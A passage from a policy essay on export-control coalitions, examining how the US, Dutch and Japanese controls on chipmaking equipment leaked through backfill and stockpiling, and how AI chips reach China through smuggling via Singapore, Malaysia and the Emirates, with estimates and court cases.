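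Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, treat substitutes and complements within a single formula. They study a "hegemon", a large country that threatens to cut others off from its inputs, alone or with a coalition. Its power over a country is the profit that the country's producers would lose. The target is a small economy that buys at constant prices and has time to rearrange its purchases. If the coalition controls a share ω of the foreign supply of some input, cutting it off multiplies the cost of the foreign bundle by

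(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily the buyer can replace one country's version with another's. As σ falls towards 1, each version becomes indispensable, and withholding any one of them is as effective as withholding them all.

With σ at 6, the economists' benchmark for goods, the results are very different from the table. A alone raises the cost by 15%, A and B by 38%, and A, B and C by 82%. D, which added least in the worked example, adds most here because the increase becomes infinite when it joins, meaning the target can buy nothing abroad and has to rely on domestic production.

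The results differ because the formula and the worked example make different assumptions about how much D, the last outsider, can supply. In the formula, D sells the target as much as the target wants at the old price, so even a supplier with a 5% share can meet all of the target's demand. In the worked example, D can expand only from 5 machines to 8. The formula probably suits software or payment services better, because a provider can add customers quickly. The example is closer to chipmaking equipment, which takes factories and trained staff to produce.

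The size of the target matters too. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that an alternative provider with 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to resist much of a hegemon's pressure. China is far too large for this to apply to chipmaking equipment, because a toolmaker with 10% of the market could not equip most of China's chip plants, at least not soon.

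The formula also measures financial loss, because it is meant to estimate how large a concession a threat could extract. A government that wants to keep chips out of weapons laboratories cares about only a small part of what the target buys. The target could lose a lot of money and still get the few thousand chips its military wants.

### Members that sign but do not enforce

If B joins the group but its firms keep selling and backfilling as before, net denial stays at 20, again ignoring diversion. It could fall below 20 if A's exporters see B's firms taking their customers and start breaking the rules themselves, as Toshiba Machine did under CoCom.

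A government that won't give up established trade could still help a good deal by promising not to take over other members' customers. Suppose that B keeps its existing sales of 30 machines but prevents its firms from selling any more. Net denial rises from 20 to 38, because 18 of the 30 backfilled machines had come from B. If B also halves its existing sales, net denial reaches 53, compared with 68 for full compliance. The other members would need sales records to check the promise, though, since a new order can look much like the renewal of an old one.

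### Five years later

Spare capacity can grow. Suppose that after five years each outsider can sell three times what it originally sold. A's control alone now denies nothing, because B, C and D can replace all 50 machines. Adding B brings net denial to 40, adding C brings it to 85, and adding D brings it to 100. C's contribution has risen from 24 to 45, which is more than B's, and D's has risen from 8 to 15. A small supplier becomes more important the longer a control lasts. It may also be easier to recruit at the start, before its firms have built a business on other countries' restrictions.

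The strict American controls on satellites may be an example. *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020), a commentary by the economist Martin Chorzempa for the Center for a New American Security, reports that American firms' share of the satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Foreign firms might have gained ground even without the controls.

The target can also learn to make the item itself. If it produces 30 machines a year by the fifth year, it will be only 70 short that year, even if every foreign supplier is in the group and no machines are diverted. No new member can withhold those 30, although one that supplies parts or tools for making them might slow production.

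Something like this is happening in China. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese toolmakers had about 10–15% of their home market before the allied controls tightened, and their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. Their worldwide share is still small, though it rose from 1.2% in 2021 to 6.5% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026). The two sources presumably define the market differently, since together they would imply that China buys less than a fifth of the world's chipmaking equipment, when it buys much more. Because the steps are complements, the average share matters less than the share at the hardest step, and a Chinese plant with domestic machines for everything except lithography still needs a foreign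 lithography machine.

Targets may start preparing before a control takes effect. In the model in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), producers who expect a cut-off move production home in advance. The same economists used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and they report that Chinese firms responded to the American chip controls by doing more research and development at home. A government that spends two years publicly courting another supplier gives the target two years to prepare, and the harm from the delay could outweigh the benefit of adding a minor supplier.

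### Getting the useful countries to join

The country that would add most to a coalition often has little wish to join. *Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of world trade, with links between industries, to compare possible partners in the 2012 sanctions on Iran. By acting jointly, the actual coalition increased Iran's loss by 20% relative to unilateral action. If China had joined, Iran's loss would have risen by nearly 75%. These percentages do not apply to chip controls, because the sanctions were economy-wide and some restricted Iran's exports. But the same problem arises with any large supplier or trading hub that profits from staying outside.

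Pressure on such countries has limits. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) divides the world outside the United States and China into allies, which by assumption can use only one power's products, and "boundary" countries, which use both. A boundary country has less to fear from losing American technology if Chinese technology can replace it. Many possible transit and host countries are more like boundary countries than allies. To recruit them, Washington would probably have to offer something Chinese suppliers can't match, such as reliable access to the best AI chips. That access becomes less valuable as Chinese chips improve.

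A leading government also has to decide whether to press a foreign firm or the firm's government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with the choice between ASML and the Dutch government, although its formal model covers a slightly different case, a small country's use of a rival power's technology. Pressing firms works well when there are many of them and each ignores how its own compliance weakens the others' position. A government takes those effects into account, so it is harder to push. But the leader can threaten sectors that depend on it heavily and ask the government to change the behaviour of firms the leader couldn't otherwise reach. In the model, pressing the government becomes the better choice when the disputed activity does the leader more harm.

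The model assumes that the country under pressure has many small firms, but ASML alone dominates Dutch lithography, so the main advantage of pressing firms largely disappears. The worked example gives another reason to bring in the government. A firm can stop its own sales, but only a government can stop the country's other firms from replacing them, or license and inspect the traders who divert goods.

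Narrowing a control may also help recruit members without pressure. Chorzempa argues that controls work best when they address well-defined threats that other suppliers also recognise. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a hegemon that credibly limits its demands can gain power, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. A narrower control denies the target less at first, but it may deny more in the end if it brings in B or persuades the target to put off building its own machines.

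## The American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

Chipmaking equipment is the closest real case to the worked example. The United States imposed controls alone in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan, the other main suppliers, introduced their own within a year. But the Dutch and Japanese rules were narrower than the American ones, and Chinese chipmakers had months to buy machines before those rules took effect.

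### How the three governments came to act together

In 2019, at American urging, the Netherlands stopped licensing exports to China of the most important chipmaking machines, those for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The United States put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020, but with a fairly lenient licensing policy. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigative report published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, of which BIS approved 110 and refused 22.

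The October 2022 rules went much further. BIS wanted to stop Chinese-owned plants from making advanced chips, which it defined by generation. The industry labels generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. BIS set the threshold for processors at 16/14 nm and set similar thresholds for memory chips.

BIS listed 11 types of machine that are useful only for making advanced chips. It required a licence to sell them to any plant in China, and would normally refuse one if the plant was Chinese-owned. Many other machines can make both older and advanced chips, and exporters needed a licence for these only if the plant made advanced chips. SMIC therefore lost access to all American machines for its 14 nm plants, but could still buy everything except the 11 listed types for its 28 nm plants. BIS was more lenient with foreign-owned plants, and gave South Korean and Taiwanese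 companies one-year authorisations to keep equipping their plants in China.

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons why Washington did not wait for its allies. Chinese companies were already buying machines as fast as they could, and the American government wanted to show that it would bear costs itself before asking others to. Acting first was a gamble because, in CSIS's view, China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

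In late January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". People who knew its contents told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had promised not to let their firms sell replacements for the American machines, and to restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines.

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls to parliament on 8 March 2023. The government issued the regulation in June, and it took effect on 1 September. It covered ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors. Japan published draft rules on 31 March and took comments until 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. The rules took effect on 23 July and covered 23 items, including eleven kinds of machine for depositing thin films, three for etching, three for cleaning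 and four items for lithography.

The Netherlands and Japan have since expanded their controls. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for older immersion machines in September 2024 and for some measuring and inspection equipment in 2025. Japan announced stronger controls in early 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*). *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists a further Japanese rule from 2026 on FPGAs, which are chips that the buyer can reconfigure after purchase.

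### Why neither ally named China

Neither government mentioned China or the January understanding when it announced its controls. Schreinemacher's letter gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* attributes these omissions to fear of Chinese retaliation, which was probably also why the understanding was kept secret.

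CSIS surveyed allied governments' legal powers and found that they generally have no equivalent of the American controls that apply to one whole country. Japan's rule formally covers every destination. But according to *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, exporters need an individual licence for about 160 countries, including China, while a general licence covers 42 others, including Taiwan and Singapore. Japan could therefore look closely at sales to China without naming it. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict Japan has been, because the authorities don't disclose how much trade they stop. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan, unlike the United States, would not presume that licences should be refused.

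The Dutch government had to find a legal basis for controlling immersion machines, because the Wassenaar list did not cover them. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or can print features of 45 nm or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nm, and the list's formula for feature size ignores the repeated exposures that let the machines make advanced chips.

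EU law gave the Netherlands two possible legal bases for its controls. Article 4 of the dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. CSIS at first expected the Dutch to use this power, because Washington had worked to document China's use of supercomputers in nuclear weapons research. The Dutch regulation instead relied on Article 9, which allows national controls for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan could find a legal basis more easily because its 1949 foreign trade law refers broadly to peace and security.

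### What the allied rules leave out

The Netherlands and Japan could add machines to their export control lists under existing laws, but they had much less power to restrict services or sales to named customers. The table compares the three countries' rules as *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) and CSIS describe them. Chris McGuire worked on the American controls in government and told Congress in November 2025 that they should be tighter.

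| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Listed types need a licence for all of China; every type needs one for plants that make advanced chips | Listed types need a licence, including immersion DUV machines | 23 listed items, and later additions, need a licence |
| Named customers | Entity List, which generally covers all American goods | No equivalent list | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
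| Servicing | Needs a licence at plants that make advanced chips | Largely unrestricted | Largely unrestricted |
| Parts | Need a licence for most Chinese toolmakers | Restricted only if specially designed for listed machines | Restricted only if specially designed for listed machines |
| Staff | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production, even with foreign goods | No equivalent | No equivalent |

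The table overstates the difference on named customers. Dutch and Japanese officials can refuse an application to export a listed machine because of who the buyer is, and the House committee reports that both countries do restrict some machines in this way. But they can't easily stop unlisted machines from going to a plant they distrust. EU countries would have to use sanctions. McGuire told Congress that SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, is cut off from American technology but has continued to receive allied machines and maintenance.

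The governments disagree about servicing and staff partly because they read the same kind of law differently. All of them can stop their citizens from helping with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS decided that work on advanced chips in China could count as such help, but America's allies do not accept this. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without support from ASML's engineers.

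Freedom to sell parts helps Chinese toolmakers more than Chinese chipmakers. The United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of subsystems for chipmaking machines, and toolmakers often design machines to take either country's version. When the United States cut off most Chinese toolmakers, they could turn to Japanese suppliers. Japan's promise about complete machines did not prevent this backfill.

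A firm can also move production out of its government's reach. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea, and Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. American toolmakers did much the same, as the trade figures below suggest. In December 2024 the United States mostly closed this route by extending its foreign direct product rule to foreign-made machines that contain any chip made with American technology, which in practice means all of them. But it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and the MATCH Act would use American law to close the gaps that remain in their controls.

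Legal powers don't fully explain the months of delay. CSIS points out that Japan and the Netherlands eventually acted under powers they already had, so weak political will or poor American diplomacy must also have contributed.

### The rush to buy

Japan gave nearly four months' notice of its controls and the Netherlands nearly six, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up. A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

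The buying continued after the rules took effect. The Dutch government let ASML keep shipping the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi estimate that from September to December 2023, Chinese imports of the main category of Dutch lithography machine were about six times what they would have expected from their comparison.

Chinese buyers then turned to an older model, the NXT:1980i. It needed an American licence if it was going to certain advanced plants, but not if the buyer said it was for an older production line. It can make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently than newer models. The House committee found that Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newly controlled NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion machines in all in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021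 and 2022. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

The Dutch controls changed what China bought, but they left an older machine, a close substitute, on sale for another year. Even after September 2024 that machine needed only a licence, and McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that Dutch rules still permitted its export.

### Sales by the five largest toolmakers

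The House committee obtained sales records from the five firms that make an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together they sold China $38 billion of goods and services in their 2024 financial years, which was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their worldwide revenue. Tokyo Electron's share reached 44%, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). This gives Japan's government a reason to hesitate over further controls.

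The committee paid particular attention to "restricted" companies, those on at least one of three American lists, and their known affiliates.

| 2024 | Sales to China | Sales to companies already restricted at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three American firms | over $20 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML | over $11.5 billion | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | over $5.5 billion | $1.23 billion |

American firms' sales to companies already restricted fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while the two foreign firms' sales more than tripled. The committee concludes that allied firms undermined the American restrictions. This conclusion has some merit, especially for Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with the American firms.

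But the figures overstate how much of this was backfill. The Americans' annual revenue from such sales fell by about $1 billion, or 56%, to $786 million. The foreign firms gained at least $2.8 billion, mostly at ASML, and American firms don't make machines that compete with its main product. Some of the increase also comes from how restricted companies are defined. For example, the United States put the memory maker YMTC on its Entity List in December 2022, so an ASML machine sold to YMTC in 2023 counts as a sale to a restricted company, but one sold a year earlier does not. And two of the three lists restrict investment or identify companies with military ties, rather than controlling exports.

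The American firms look worse when the same report counts sales to every company restricted by February 2025, including sales made before the restriction. By that count, two of the American firms made 20% of their worldwide 2024 revenue from restricted companies, and the two foreign firms made 19%. Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to companies that Washington restricted later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suggests that the companies restricted later were standing in for those already restricted. It does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

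If that is right, much of the leakage through named-customer controls would have continued even if every ally had copied the American list, because Chinese companies can set up new buyers faster than BIS can list them. This is the committee's main argument for controlling machine sales to all of China. It also weakens the case for pressing allies to adopt the Entity List as it stands.

### Did allied exports replace American ones?

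Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, used customs data on monthly exports from 36 countries between January 2018 and September 2023 to estimate the effects of the controls. The study compared each country's sales of chipmaking equipment to China with the level expected from its other trade with China, its equipment sales elsewhere and China's equipment purchases from other countries. After October 2022, American equipment exports to China were 63% lower than expected. Japanese exports did not differ significantly from the expected level, so there was no clear sign that Japanese machines were replacing American ones.

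The Dutch result depends on whether the analysis adjusts for the rush. Without an adjustment, the change after October 2022 is too small to distinguish from chance. Allowing for a separate effect from April 2023, Hayakawa estimates that Dutch exports fell by about 61% after the American rules and then nearly quadrupled, which left them about 50% above their level before October 2022. Hayakawa suggests that Dutch machines contain more American technology than Japanese ones, and so came under American rules more often. Delivery dates may also matter, because ASML sells a small number of very expensive machines and a few late deliveries can change a whole quarter's figures.

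Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi then studied Japan's own controls, using data up to December 2023. They compared Japanese exports to China with exports to the 42 destinations under a general licence, and chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machinery. Relative to both, equipment exports to China rose by about 21% between the announcement and the start of the controls, and from August 2023 they were about 75% higher than before the announcement. They should have fallen if the controls had reduced trade.

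The rise in exports after the controls took effect probably came from sales of uncontrolled machines. Japanese customs data put all chipmaking equipment under one code, so a large increase in these sales can hide a fall in sales of the 23 controlled items. Chinese import data, which separate ten kinds of equipment, give some support to this. Imports from Japan of machines for physical vapour deposition, a way of coating chips with thin films, fell by about 65%, while imports of one group of lithography machines rose fivefold. The economists think the lithography machines were probably older models, which Chinese firms may use to make power chips for electric cars.

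These results don't fully agree with the study by Bonnet and colleagues, who found no significant fall in American equipment exports and a large rise in European and Japanese ones. Their study used different comparisons, and its data run to August 2024, so they include many more of the purchases that Chinese firms made ahead of later controls.

A further problem with all three studies is that customs data record where a machine was shipped from, not who made it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compared American toolmakers' sales to China with exports of such machines from the United States. The two were almost equal in 2016, but sales were 1.6 times exports by 2021 and 3.1 times by 2024. KLA makes machines in Israel and Singapore, and Lam has its largest factory in Malaysia. A good part of the fall that Hayakawa measured may therefore be American firms replacing their own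 exports with shipments from other countries.

Hayakawa tested South Korean memory chips but not South Korean equipment, so we don't know whether South Korean toolmakers gained. Later figures for Japan show no sign of a collapse after the rush. China imported $3.33 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan in the second quarter of 2025, 2.1% more than a year earlier, according to TrendForce (2025).

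### What Chinese plants can make

In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that China could not make processors more advanced than 7 nm at scale. China's best plants were two generations behind the leading companies in 2019 and three behind by 2025. A plant that used only Chinese machines could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. The House committee mentions a prototype Chinese DUV machine being tested at SMIC, but no commercially viable one.

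Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production vary widely. The American government thought Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. Another analysis that the House committee cites put the figure at about 800,000, because of a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, and at about 300,000 for 2026 if memory remained scarce. By comparison, American companies expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Huawei's best chip had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American one.

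Supporters of the controls say these figures show that the three countries have held back the machines that matter most. This is largely true of EUV, but the contribution of the 2023 arrangement is harder to judge because the Dutch had already stopped licensing EUV machines in 2019. The 2023 rules added a ban in practice on the newer immersion machines, and limits on advanced deposition and etching equipment. These limits probably reduced the number of working chips that Chinese plants get from each silicon wafer, though China softened the effect by buying many of the older immersion machines.

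Critics reply that the arrangement mainly affected when and from whom China bought its machines. They argue in an article carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) that broad American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American toolmakers by buying from third countries and developing its own machines.

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese chipmakers bought machines early. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, which suggests that many machines had yet to be installed. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025. The controls still hurt chipmakers that buy early. A chipmaker that buys five years' worth of machines in two has to pay for them sooner, and gets 2024 models when it might have wanted 2028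 ones. How long the stockpile stays useful depends heavily on spare parts and repairs, which the allied rules mostly don't restrict. I would therefore expect a control on servicing to have more effect now than it would have had in 2022, when China had fewer machines to maintain.

The effect on Chinese toolmakers is more disputed. CSIS argued in late 2024 that their growth had causes that predated the controls. China set targets for domestic machines in 2015. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American equipment from its plants, with more than 800 people working on it full-time, even though no significant American control applied to the company then. The eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers increased their research spending quickly before and after 2022, though somewhat more slowly from 2021 onwards. On this evidence, the controls increased China's wish to replace foreign machines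 but also made replacing them harder by cutting off American parts and expertise.

Later figures give the critics more support. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Some of that rise may be temporary, since chipmakers that have stockpiled foreign machines buy fewer new ones, which raises the domestic share even if domestic sales don't grow. But ten points is a large rise for one year, and Japanese parts probably contributed to it.

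### What South Korea and Germany would add

CSIS argued in 2023 that South Korea and Germany needed to join. South Korea is a small but sophisticated producer of chipmaking equipment, so it is closest to D in the worked example, a minor supplier whose importance grows if its firms have time to expand. Asia Business Daily reported in early 2025 that the new Dutch and Japanese controls might present opportunities for South Korean firms.

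Since December 2024, however, the American foreign direct product rule has covered South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory, even when shipped from South Korea. Washington has left open the possibility of exempting South Korea if it adopts equivalent controls. Whether South Korean membership would reduce leakage therefore depends on which controls it adopts. If Seoul copied the Dutch and Japanese rules and received the same exemption, South Korean firms could be freer to service Chinese plants and sell unlisted machines than they are now.

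The gain would come from enforcement, because South Korean officials can inspect exporters and follow engineers in a way that BIS cannot. They have already used a law on protecting industrial technology to block transfers to China that had no direct link to weapons. Enforcement probably matters most for memory, because forecasts of Huawei's output depend so heavily on it. American rules already seem to have had some effect on memory exports. Hayakawa estimates that the value of South Korean memory chip exports to China fell by 39% after the United States tightened its rule against Huawei in 2020, and by a further 31% after October 2022, though these figures cover all memory chips, not just advanced ones.

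Germany matters because of the parts its firms make. Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business without them. German export controls would add little to the restrictions on complete ASML machines, because the Dutch government already decides whether those can go to China. They would matter for optics that a German firm might sell directly to a Chinese lithography company, and for replacement parts that keep older machines running.

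Chinese toolmakers already seem to lack optics of Zeiss's quality, and the House committee reports that they have been looking for less efficient workarounds. A German control might therefore change little at first. It would mostly guard against sales that could begin once a Chinese firm had a lithography machine good enough to justify better lenses. The EU's common list already covers some equipment for EUV lithography and thin-film deposition. Berlin could still add the older DUV parts and repair work.

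## AI chips, cloud access and models: the countries that host and resell

Chinese chipmakers that lost access to American machines could often buy Dutch or Japanese ones, but a Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia's best AI chips has no comparable foreign seller. American firms design nearly all the leading chips, and American licensing also covers those made in Taiwan. Huawei is the main alternative inside China, but *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the share could be around 1% if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Other suppliers can therefore replace little of what the controls block, so adding another supplier country would help little.

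Diversion and remote access matter much more, because many countries buy, host or resell these chips. In the worked example, this is the case where A makes nearly everything and the valuable recruit is T, the transit country. But many countries could play that role, and what their governments can do depends on the channel.

| Channel | American powers | Powers of the host or transit country |
|---|---|---|
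| Resale of chips | Require a licence for the re-export; prosecute sellers within reach of American courts | Require an export permit, inspect cargo and premises, prosecute false declarations |
| Chips in foreign data centres | Require a licence for the sale, depending on who owns the data centre or rents from it | Make operators identify their customers and turn some away |
| Model weights and services | Require a licence to send weights abroad; power over remote use is in dispute | Control models that local firms develop; set security rules for weights stored locally |

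### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers infer the number from court cases and newspaper investigations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each was likely to sell, and estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

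Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling in two ways. For the diversion estimate, Epoch added up the chips that indictments and press reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100). It then reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. For the resale estimate, it followed CNAS's method, assuming 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

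The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. Epoch combined them, with more weight on diversion, into an estimate of 660,000. (This is above the midpoint because both distributions have long upper tails.)

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
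| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch used CNAS's method for half of its work. All the estimates rely heavily on the same newspaper reports.

Two alleged schemes, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of diversions. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse, the total would fall by almost two-fifths.

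The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. At 10%, ten chips are smuggled for every one detected, and at 80%, only 1.25 are. At the low end of Epoch's smuggling estimates, smuggling is a secondary source of computing power for China, and at the high end it provides more than all the legal sources.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on smuggling. In September 2026 Epoch reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importers have little reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap may have other causes. Customs services usually record imports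 by country of origin, so a server assembled in Malaysia but sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, looked for individual shipments instead. It found 50, worth about $13.4 million in all, that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is a tiny fraction of what the other methods imply, though C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. Of the three transit countries, only India belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership of a regime that agrees on control lists evidently doesn't guarantee that a country will catch resellers.

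### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In the largest prosecution so far, the US Justice Department indicted several Supermicro employees and arrested a company executive. Prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a pass-through company, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. Epoch notes that prosecutors specifically allege in the indictment that only $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. The allegations have not been proved in court.

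According to the indictment, the pass-through company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. A local official who visited its premises might have noticed. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company long before the indictment became public, but an American hold can't recover servers that have already left.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia, is less direct. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, containing at least 136,000 processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none was smuggled. C4ADS traced the company to a network of owners who "may have ties" to China.

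Smuggling chips is profitable enough to continue despite considerable enforcement. Epoch estimates that a diverted chip resells for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who pays the manufacturer's price and loses every shipment that officials stop would break even if they stopped a third of shipments at the lower resale price (1 − 1/1.5), or half at the higher one (1 − 1/2). Freight, commissions and the fear of prison would lower those thresholds. But Epoch's median detection rate of 25% includes schemes that investigators uncovered only after the chips had gone, so the share they stop in time must be smaller. A transit country would probably have to inspect much more than it does now to make smuggling unprofitable.

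### What Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates changed

Singapore has mostly relied on prosecution. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about who would receive servers worth about $390 million. Singapore-based companies had bought the servers and sent them on to Malaysia. The charge reflects the government's legal position. Its foreign minister told parliament that Singapore is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it will not let companies use false statements to get around them. A trader who told the supplier the truth would therefore not have committed fraud, but presumably would not have got the chips.

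Customs checks in Singapore can catch only some of the trade, because most of the Nvidia products that companies bought through Singapore never passed through its port. The government said in 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up about 1% of Nvidia's revenue, far less than the share Nvidia billed to customers there.

Malaysia tightened its rules in 2025. In March the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and announced a task force to tighten regulation, according to Fortune (2025). On 14 July the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. It used section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. The section requires exporters to give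 at least 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

The permit rule gives Malaysian officials a legal reason to stop a shipment. They had largely lacked one for unlisted chips. It is unclear how much the rule has reduced smuggling. Epoch's trade figures combine 2024 and 2025, so they don't separate the months before the rule from those after it. The rule also has no effect on chips that stay in Malaysia.

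The United Arab Emirates made its changes as part of a deal to get chips, without a public smuggling case. G42, the country's leading AI company, said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security assurances negotiated with the US and Emirati governments. In May 2025 the Emirates agreed to align its national security rules with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions.

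One reason for the difference may be that Washington had more to offer the Emirates. It has required licences for advanced chips going there since 2023, so it could attach conditions to each approval. It introduced a comparable requirement for Singapore and Malaysia only in November 2026. The Emirates also has a few very large buyers, which are easier to watch than hundreds of trading companies.

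Malaysia also has options besides American technology. In December 2026 the Swedish news site Techkoll reported that the country was building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. A government in that position may welcome American chips without wanting to enforce US export controls on them.

### Data centres with Chinese owners or tenants

A Chinese company can use chips abroad by owning a data centre there through a subsidiary or by renting computing time from someone else. American law treats the two differently.

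In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters in China, even when the chips were shipped to another country. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that system, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

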